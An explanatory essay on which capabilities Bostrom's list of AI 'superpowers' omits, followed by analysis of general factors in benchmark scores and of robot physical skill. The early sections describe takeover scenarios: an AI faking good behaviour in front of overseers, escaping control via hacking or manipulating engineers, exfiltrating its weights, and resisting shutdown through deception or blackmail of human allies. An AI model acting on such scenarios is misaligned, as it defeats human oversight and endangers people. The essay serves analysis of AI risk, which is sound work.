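# Capabilities that lists of AI superpowers leave out

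## What do the well-known lists of AI superpowers contain?

In the literature on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, a cognitive superpower is a skill in which an AI system substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in chapter six of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), which names six such skills: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom chose them because they would be particularly useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world, an event known as AI takeover. Other writers have since reworded the six or made lists for their own purposes. Critics object that Bostrom's list leaves out things that power depends on, such as a body, experience on the job, or people willing to help.

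### What each superpower is for

Every skill on the list has a job in a takeover. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group that went through the book in 2014, summarises the jobs roughly as follows:

- Intelligence amplification lets the system bootstrap its own intelligence.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation helps it escape human control, gain support and steer people towards the actions it wants from them.
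- Hacking gets it stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and offers another way out of human control.
- Technology research gives it military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity earns the money that a takeover would cost.

Each of the six headings covers several smaller skills. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) mentions strategic planning, forecasting, social and psychological modelling, rhetorical persuasion and the design of advanced technologies among the abilities Bostrom has in mind. A skill that seems to be missing from the list may already be part of one of the headings.

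To have the hacking superpower, a system would have to outdo, by a wide margin, everyone else in the world who attacks or defends computers, combined. Matching the best team at an intelligence agency would not be enough. The threshold is also relative, so it rises if the rest of civilisation gets better, for example by using AI tools of its own.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. In the second, it becomes the main force behind its own improvement and undergoes an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in ability during which it may develop any superpowers it lacks. In the third, it prepares covertly by working out a robust long-term plan, behaving well in front of humans and escaping their control if it needs to. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing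 people at the outset to remove opposition. The second phase depends almost entirely on intelligence amplification and the third mostly on strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, while the products of technology research would presumably decide the outcome of the fourth.

The system ends up with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. Benthall (2017), who rejects Bostrom's conclusion in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, quotes him as describing enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay by another critic, reconstructs the main argument of Bostrom's book. In that reconstruction, the first premise is that someone will probably develop superintelligence within decades to centuries, and the second is that some superintelligent agent will then probably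 gain a decisive strategic advantage. The list of superpowers helps explain how a superintelligent agent could gain that advantage.

### Why Bostrom did not need a complete list

A list of six superpowers might leave some out. Bostrom's answer to this worry distinguishes what a system can do now, its direct reach, from what it could come to do, its indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, explains the distinction through his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The three differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could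 eventually build the other two.

Bostrom writes that for a system able to improve its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach" (quoted in a reader's notes on chapter 6, *Superintelligence*, 2020). For example, instead of learning social skills by talking to people, a system that is excellent at AI research can design a better system, or a new component for itself, that has those skills. Intelligence amplification is therefore the most important of the six superpowers, since in principle it produces the other five.

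Other starting points might work as well. One participant in the reading group pointed out that an extraordinarily persuasive system could get human AI researchers to improve it. A system that was extraordinarily good at making or stealing money could pay them to do so. The same participant thought that technology research plus a basic ability to navigate the economy would imply economic productivity, and could not imagine a strategizing superpower that was anything more than skill at more specific things. If that is right, the six superpowers overlap a good deal, and the list is better read as a set of useful places to start than as an inventory of everything a powerful system needs.

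Because of indirect reach, a critic has to do more than name a skill that Bostrom left out. Bostrom can reply that a system with the listed skills would acquire the missing one, so the critic has to argue that the system could not do so or would take too long. Whether indirect reach works as Bostrom supposed is disputed. Benthall, for example, argues that a system cannot improve its predictions much without data and hardware from outside.

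### Power and intelligence

Bostrom's argument connects intelligence with power, so its strength depends on what the two words mean. The literature on takeover uses "power" in a fairly settled way. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts a rough definition from Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, on which power is the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money is the clearest example, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it. Other examples are authority, allies, and control of a versatile technology such as computing or energy generation.

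Bales also distinguishes power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do a broad range of things. A hermit with a fusion reactor could do many things but would have little power over others.

On this definition, power is something an agent has, whereas a superpower is something it is good at. Some of the additions that critics want, especially money and allies, are kinds of power. A fair comparison with Bostrom's list has to be about the skill of acquiring and keeping them.

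Intelligence is harder. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but Benthall complains that he never defines intelligence itself in a way that anyone could quantify. He reasons with it as a quantity all the same. His model of self-improvement is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power") and *R* is how strongly it resists improvement ("recalcitrance"). As Benthall notes, none of the three has units.

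Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations makes the link between intelligence and power true by definition. The definition is short, and it avoids judging machines by how much they resemble people. But power is whatever helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so an agent that gains power also becomes more intelligent by this definition. A prisoner would become more intelligent on the day of release, with no change in the brain. The claim that more intelligent systems will be more powerful then tells us very little about the world, because no evidence could count against it. Bostrom's list also couldn't leave anything out, because any missing item that mattered, such as a robot arm or a bank account, would count as part of intelligence.

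Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, deliberately avoids this. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he rules out the broader sense of "achieving objectives" in a footnote. He accepts that intelligence in his sense has many dimensions but does not think this prevents comparison, since houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

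With this meaning, evidence can support or undermine the link between intelligence and power, and some evidence is awkward for it. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar objection in his review of Bostrom's book when he asked whether a superintelligent machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith's sense of the word is more useful for asking what a list of superpowers omits, because it allows a system to be very intelligent and still lack something it needs.

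### Two later lists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took his list of AI strengths directly from Bostrom's chapter. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he describes a system that researches how to build better AI, hacks into software across the world, manipulates human psychology, quickly generates vast wealth, makes better plans than humans could imagine and develops weapons able to overpower human militaries. The six items match Bostrom's one for one, with small changes. Karnofsky narrows technology research to weapons, includes in planning the prudence not to attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop, and allows that human allies may hold the wealth.

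Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on any of this, because systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough copies of them. He assumes these systems have no bodies but can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. In an appendix on how they might avoid being switched off, he says they would need human allies, whom they might win by deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. They would also need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safely, and somebody or something to operate robots and military equipment. Bostrom's six superpowers would help with each of these needs, but Karnofsky's list looks quite different from Bostrom's and is closer to what the critics ask for.

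The second list was made for testing real systems. It comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper proposes that developers check their models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and it lists nine: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation.

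Most of the nine have a clear home among Bostrom's six:

- Cyber-offense is hacking, with the extra detail that a model working as a coding assistant could plant subtle bugs to exploit later.
- Deception and persuasion both fall under social manipulation, and political strategy combines social manipulation with strategizing in settings with many actors.
- Long-horizon planning is strategizing, but the definition is more demanding about how the plan fares. The model should adapt sensibly to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, and should cope with novel settings without much trial and error.
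- AI development corresponds to intelligence amplification, except that the model builds or improves other AI systems, or helps people do so, where Bostrom has in mind a system improving itself.
- Weapons acquisition covers part of technology research, and it also includes gaining access to weapons that already exist.

Situational awareness is new as a separate item. A model has it if it knows that it is a model, knows things about itself and its surroundings (which company trained it, where the servers are, who has administrative access) and can tell training, testing and real use apart. Bostrom's six headings don't include it, but his covert phase assumes it, since a system can hardly fake good behaviour for observers it doesn't know about.

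Self-proliferation combines old and new capabilities. A model that breaks out through a software vulnerability is hacking, and one that escapes by getting an engineer to break the rules is using social manipulation. If it then earns money from crowdwork or ransomware, that is economic productivity, which appears nowhere else among the nine. The new part is that the model uses the money to buy cloud computing and run a large number of other AI systems. It may also smuggle out its own code and weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

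Some of these differences come from the list's purpose. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to catch misuse by people as well as takeover by machines, and they were concerned with harm on a scale such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far short of world domination. By their standard, a model can therefore be dangerous with skills far below Bostrom's threshold. They call their list non-exhaustive and leave out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet. It also makes sense for evaluators to separate deception from persuasion, even if one heading would cover both, because a test for one may not detect the other.

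They also note that a model does not always need to have a capability itself, because the user can sometimes supply it, or the model can outsource it to crowdworkers or other AI systems. This weakens the case for many proposed additions.

Carlsmith's argument contains a shorter list. He requires advanced capability, meaning that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. This is close to Bostrom's list, but Carlsmith adds two conditions of a different kind. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and the models of the world it uses for planning must represent, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining power over humans. A program could be better at chemistry than any chemist and meet neither condition.

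### The proposed additions

Bostrom's readers were suggesting additions to his list within months of publication. When the organiser of a reading group asked which strategically important cognitive skills he had missed, one participant copied out a long list of human mental functions, including exploration, empathy and the allocation of attention, and left others to work out whether his six superpowers already covered them. Another suggested novel physics research. A third thought book learning would not be enough to master Bostrom's list, because practical projects involve trial and error and outsiders gain access to sensitive information only as they build trust.

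Two other suggestions concerned the physical world. One participant wanted to add sensing to the list because telescopes, microscopes, DNA sequencing and surveillance were improving so fast. They also wanted to treat the handling of real objects as a separate set of skills, since a robot is hardware as well as software. Another participant said they would worry more about an AI running a shipping conglomerate than one trading shares, because the shipping system would have the skills to deal with the physical world. Bostrom could reply that he was listing *cognitive* superpowers. That would explain why the list leaves out bodies, but it wouldn't show that a system could do without them.

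Other candidates come from later work. Benthall compares the six superpowers with the goals that Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to adopt as means to its ends, and the two lists partly match. Technology research corresponds to the goal of technological perfection, and intelligence amplification to cognitive enhancement. Resource acquisition is also one of those goals, but the closest superpowers are skills for earning or stealing resources, and none is specifically about keeping them. Bales notes that AI systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways humans never would, which suggests that a strong system may also need protection against opponents who look for its blind spots.

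| Proposed addition | What it means | Which of the six partly covers it | What that leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Taking in information about the surroundings through cameras, instruments and other detectors | Technology research, hacking | Having instruments in the right place |
| Physical skill | Moving about and handling objects | Technology research, which could design robots | Doing physical work before the robots exist |
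| Reliability over long tasks | Carrying out many steps in a row, and noticing and repairing one's own mistakes | Strategizing | Execution, as opposed to the plan |
| Continual learning | Lasting improvement from experience gained while working | Intelligence amplification | Knowledge that only time in a particular job provides |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what one is, how one was made and whether one is in training, under test or in use | Strategizing | Facts about oneself that general knowledge of the world may not include |
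| Autonomy | Acting without human direction | Hacking and social manipulation, as means of escape | Permission that people give freely |
| Resources | Money, computing power and property | Economic productivity, hacking | Keeping possession, especially against legal or physical seizure |
| Human allies | People who knowingly help | Social manipulation | Promises that allies have good reason to believe |
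| Resistance to exploitation | Having no weakness that a weaker opponent can find and use | Strategizing, at most | Blind spots unknown to the system itself |

A proposed addition is a real omission if lacking it could hold back a system with all six superpowers for long enough to matter. A gap in the last column does not by itself make an addition important.

The first part of the test excludes anything that the six include by definition. Long-range planning is not an omission, because a system unable to think more than a week ahead could not out-strategise the rest of civilisation, but reliable execution might be. The last part excludes gaps that the six would close quickly. For example, lacking hands delays a system by only an afternoon if it can hire a technician that day.

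The time an AI needs to acquire a missing skill matters more when it has opponents. Bostrom argues that a patient agent with no rivals, careful about its own survival, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with quite modest abilities, and that present human intelligence would be enough. A missing skill would only delay such an agent. If a system has opponents, people may notice what it is doing and switch it off during the delay, or a competitor may overtake it. The reader who doubted book learning made this point about AI projects, saying that acquiring the remaining skills might take long enough for a rival project to take off.

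Some of the slowest steps may be slow even for a system that has all the skills they require. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. Similarly, it notes that making pathogens takes biological materials and physical experiments as well as good laboratory advice. How long a system could wait would depend on its opponents, and might range from weeks if a rival were close behind to years if nobody suspected it.

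## Do AI systems have one general ability behind their test scores?

Bostrom's model of self-improvement treats intelligence as a single quantity. If he is right, the gaps in his list matter less, because a system that was good enough at hacking and strategy would probably also be good at most of the abilities his critics want to add. The main evidence for a single quantity is that AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago and still disagree about its cause.

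### Spearman's finding and how to measure it

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, meaning that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Correlation is measured from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. Spearman attributed this pattern to a single hidden variable, general intelligence or *g*.

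The pattern has held up across many populations and sets of tests, according to research reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). A person's *g* also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. The *g* scores from independently built sets of tests correlated with each other at more than 0.95.

To see how much of the variation in scores one variable could account for, researchers use principal component analysis or its close relative, factor analysis. Applied to AI systems, principal component analysis works like this:

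1. Make a table with a row for each system and a column for each test.
2. Rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. With *K* tests, the total variance is then *K*.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from system to system, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is λ₁.
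5. Divide λ₁ by *K* to get the share of the total variance that the first component explains.
6. Look for the next most variable weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. They are interchangeable, so the first component gives each the same weight, 1/√3. Its variance combines the three tests' own variances with their correlations, counting each of the three pairs twice:

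$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(3 + 6 \times 0.7) = 1 + 2 \times 0.7 = 2.4$$

The first component therefore explains 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance.

If we add a fourth test of a skill unrelated to the other three, the total variance rises to 4 and the first component stays at 2.4, so its share is 60%. The fourth test has zero weight in that component, so a system's position on the general factor gives no information about the fourth skill, even though a 60% share looks like good evidence of a general factor and is at the top of the 40–60% range typical for people.

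Parallel analysis, the usual method of deciding how many factors there are, would also miss the fourth skill. A researcher generates random data of the same size and keeps only the components that are larger than the random ones. The fourth skill forms its own component with a variance of 1, about what random data would produce, so parallel analysis would discard it as noise and keep one factor. A separate skill can show up as a second factor only if two or more tests measure it. Finding one factor in a set of tests is therefore weak evidence about any skill that the tests hardly cover.

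### One large factor and a small second one

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 large language models (the type of system behind chatbots) on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought it reflected achievement, or acquired knowledge, and found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.7, plus an eleventh unrelated to any of them, would also give a first component that accounts for 66% of the variance.

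Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with 156 newer models and 10 benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, coding, competition mathematics, long documents and command-line work. Parallel analysis pointed to one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated strongly with this factor, and the correlations, known as loadings, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

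They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on the standard benchmarks, much as expected if there is a general factor. The exception was the image version of Raven's matrices, a test of working out which figure completes a three-by-three grid. Scores on that version correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. This could be a real case of the fourth skill in the example above, but with ten models at most, the true correlation could be a good deal higher or lower.

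Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, took about 15 benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair ranked AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

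This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right. The index gets round both problems by estimating how difficult each benchmark is from the models that have taken several, and then giving more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Gregory Lewis writes the underlying formula as follows in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique of such measures:

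$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known scores.

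A single number per model summarizes benchmark scores well but misses some differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, which then had 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of agentic work, in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

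The Claude models in question date from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was concentrating on agentic coding. They were excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, so progress in one evidently did not carry over fully to the other. But the evidence is limited. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the scores look more alike than they are.

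Other analyses from 2026 differ on whether to include a second dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance in a snapshot of leading models, and parallel analysis again kept one factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, predicted them from the rest, and got the smallest errors with two dimensions. These results are compatible, since a component can be too small to distinguish from random noise and still improve predictions slightly.

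The second dimension may come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results, rather than from the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 agentic benchmarks and 16 combinations of model and harness. The first component explained 67.1% of the variance. The second explained 10.1%, and the paper attributes it to the harness. So when a model is tested on doing things with a computer, its score partly measures the harness.

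### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor changes as models develop. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete data on the five benchmarks with the best coverage, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks that test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

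| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. The fall from 92% to 64% is consistent with some models specializing in hard reasoning while others continued to rely on broad knowledge. In the last period, the first component was only 1.8 times as large as the second component, compared with 15 times in the second period.

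However, the last period contains only four models, which makes parallel analysis impossible with four tests, and Krakauer says that the second factor is only suggestive. He has better evidence for a smaller decline. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each, and the first component passed parallel analysis both times. Krakauer attributes this to companies beginning to specialise. Seven models is still a small sample, and reasoning models can't have caused this decline, because they came later.

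Krakauer also looked at the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that, beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come at the expense of another. This seems too strong. Subtracting a component that weights all the tests about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so if one is above average, the others must on the whole be below it. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

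### How a factor can appear without a shared ability

A general factor in test scores is a statistical summary, and several causes could produce it. Psychologists have known this since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that the general factor in human scores, called *g*, could arise because every test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another grow during childhood, so they become correlated even if they started out separate. Neither theory involves a single capacity that makes a person good at everything.

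AI systems' test scores could also correlate for other reasons, the simplest being that researchers pool models from different years. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children grow up. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, so scores would correlate even if the benchmarks tested entirely separate skills. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores from a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

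Krakauer tested how much release date contributes to the general factor. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on a benchmark. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. All the correlations were still positive, so pooling models released at different times exaggerates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

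Model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network, is another possible explanation for the general factor. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. He found that the dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for size. When he built a statistical model in which size influences the capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and found that the link between the general factor and size was very stable after they controlled for other model features.

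Size might increase one general ability, which then improves every score, or it might improve many separate abilities at the same time. Either would produce the same scores, so this evidence doesn't show which is happening.

Test scores may also rise together because of how companies make their models. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may make them good at the same things. Companies also try to improve on many benchmarks at once, since customers want models that can do many jobs. This would make scores rise together even if every improvement took separate work. Epoch AI calls a world with one underlying ability "deep" and one with many separately developed abilities "contingent". The difference matters for a critic's list of missing skills because, in the contingent world, a skill that no company works on could stay missing while the general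 factor went up.

### Putting people on the same scale

All these studies compare AI systems with one another, but a superpower is defined by comparison with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as the ARC-AGI benchmark and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single scale of ability can't fit both groups, because the puzzles would have to be easier than the science questions for people but harder for models.

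In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI published an extended version of the index with four axes to deal with this. Each test-taker has four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark gives each ability its own weight. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts in the field being tested. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each:

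- Fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science questions and hard mathematics.
- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as remote freelance jobs and software engineering.
- Legacy question answering, from older tests that models had mostly mastered by 2024.

By the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the scientific axis. On the agentic axis they had just about reached skilled generalists, people who are capable but not specialists in the field. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed average adults but were still behind experts. On the hardest version of GPQA, the best model scored 95%, experts in the field scored 81%, and skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers point out that questions like these mostly reward a broad memory of the subject. Being ahead on the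 scientific axis therefore doesn't mean being a better scientist.

The four axes depend on assumptions as well as data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the model produced different axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members, but this still left two solutions. The runs agreed only after the researchers added a second assumption, that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last.

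Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average adult on fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group on the agentic axis. The four-axis version still predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. That is good evidence against using one axis for people and models together, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities, or that they are these four.

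People and models also differ within a single test. Haznitrama and colleagues used a task in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. People made mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When they could see a list of their previous moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The models always had such a list, but several failed to use the information they had and scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a description in words. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found roughly the same conditions difficult as people did.

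Lewis argues that the general factor is so strong because human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, so a single axis describes each group reasonably well. If models took IQ tests, or people took AI benchmarks, he expects that the common factor would be much weaker. He adds that a scientist who was a bat would rate human vision as astonishing and human sonar as atrocious. Likewise, an AI system could be far ahead of people on the axis that best describes AI systems and still lack an ability that almost every adult has.

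### Capability has no agreed unit

Even if one axis were good enough, we would still need to know what distances along it mean. Lewis argues that current measures can rank AI systems but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30, but test scores don't have equal steps like this. If one student gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better.

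The steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index look equal because of the logistic curve in its formula. On a benchmark of average sharpness, the curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Epoch AI found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the scores about as well, but that line would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried about the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, because without it the scores determine only the order of the models.

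Benchmarks also change. Their designers want to tell the newest models apart, so new benchmarks concentrate on whatever those models are starting to be able to do. The index rises faster from 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Lewis suspects that the change of tests explains some of the acceleration, although he says his evidence is far from conclusive and would also fit a real acceleration.

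Another popular measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis finds it no better as a measure of capability. The horizon at a 50% success rate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If every extra minute represented the same gain in capability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady progress by the models would look exponential when measured in minutes.

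This is awkward for Bostrom's equation, which gives a rate of change for intelligence. If a measure doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year and ranks systems in the same order. Without a reason to prefer one measure over the other, it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence is accelerating. We would then have to describe an intelligence explosion by its effects, such as how quickly new systems take over particular jobs.

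This problem affects the definition of a superpower less, because it involves a contest with the rest of civilisation, and contests can be measured by who wins. Lewis notes that in games such as chess, a player's strength is more or less the same as the odds of winning, which do form a proper scale. He also warns against reading too much into a one-sided record. The best chess programs never lose to people, partly because they find better moves but mostly because they don't make clear mistakes. An AI hacker or strategist that always won might therefore be only slightly better than its opponents at most of what it did, but much more consistent.

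## Does an AI need physical skill to gain power?

Physical skill is the best-known ability that almost every adult has and AI systems lack. Bostrom left it off his list, which covers only cognitive abilities. How much the omission matters depends on how long robots will lag behind people and how much physical work an AI system could get others to do in the meantime.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get a computer to match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers named this observation Moravec's paradox.

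Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the brain. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. We find reasoning hard because we are not very good at it, and we are so good at walking that we don't notice the effort. An engineer copying a skill has to redo the work of evolution, so older skills should take longer to copy.

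Robots don't fit this prediction well. Animals swam and walked long before any of them used tools, so movement should be harder to engineer than handling objects, but robots are much better at moving around than at handling things. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain this more simply: small errors matter less in navigation. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but if its hand is ten centimetres off, it will miss the glass it is reaching for.

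Another objection is that nobody has rigorously tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would choose a sample of tasks without regard to difficulty, score people and machines on each, and check whether the tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines. Moravec relied on examples, which can mislead because researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and tend to give up on tasks that are hopeless for both. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. A list of famous AI problems would therefore seem to confirm the paradox even if, across all tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated.

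The paradox is more reliable as a description of one gap than as a general rule about which skills machines will acquire last. To judge how long the gap might persist, we need to know what causes it.

### Why robots lag

The usual explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learn from the text of the internet, but there is no comparable stock of recorded robot movements. Companies often have to make their own by having a person steer a robot through a task hundreds of times. *π0.5* (2025), a post by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, fits this explanation. It describes generalization, rather than dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. Generalization means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. A robot can learn to work in one kitchen from a few hours of recordings, but it needs recordings from a great many kitchens to learn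 what they have in common.

Video of people might make up for the shortage of robot data. *Introducing Index*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes an app through which volunteers and paid contributors could send the company footage of their everyday tasks. By September 2026 the collection was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. But human hands differ from robot hands, and it is unclear how much a robot can learn from watching them. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a model gained more from human video when its earlier training on robot data had been more varied. If so, video reduces the need for robot data but doesn't remove it.

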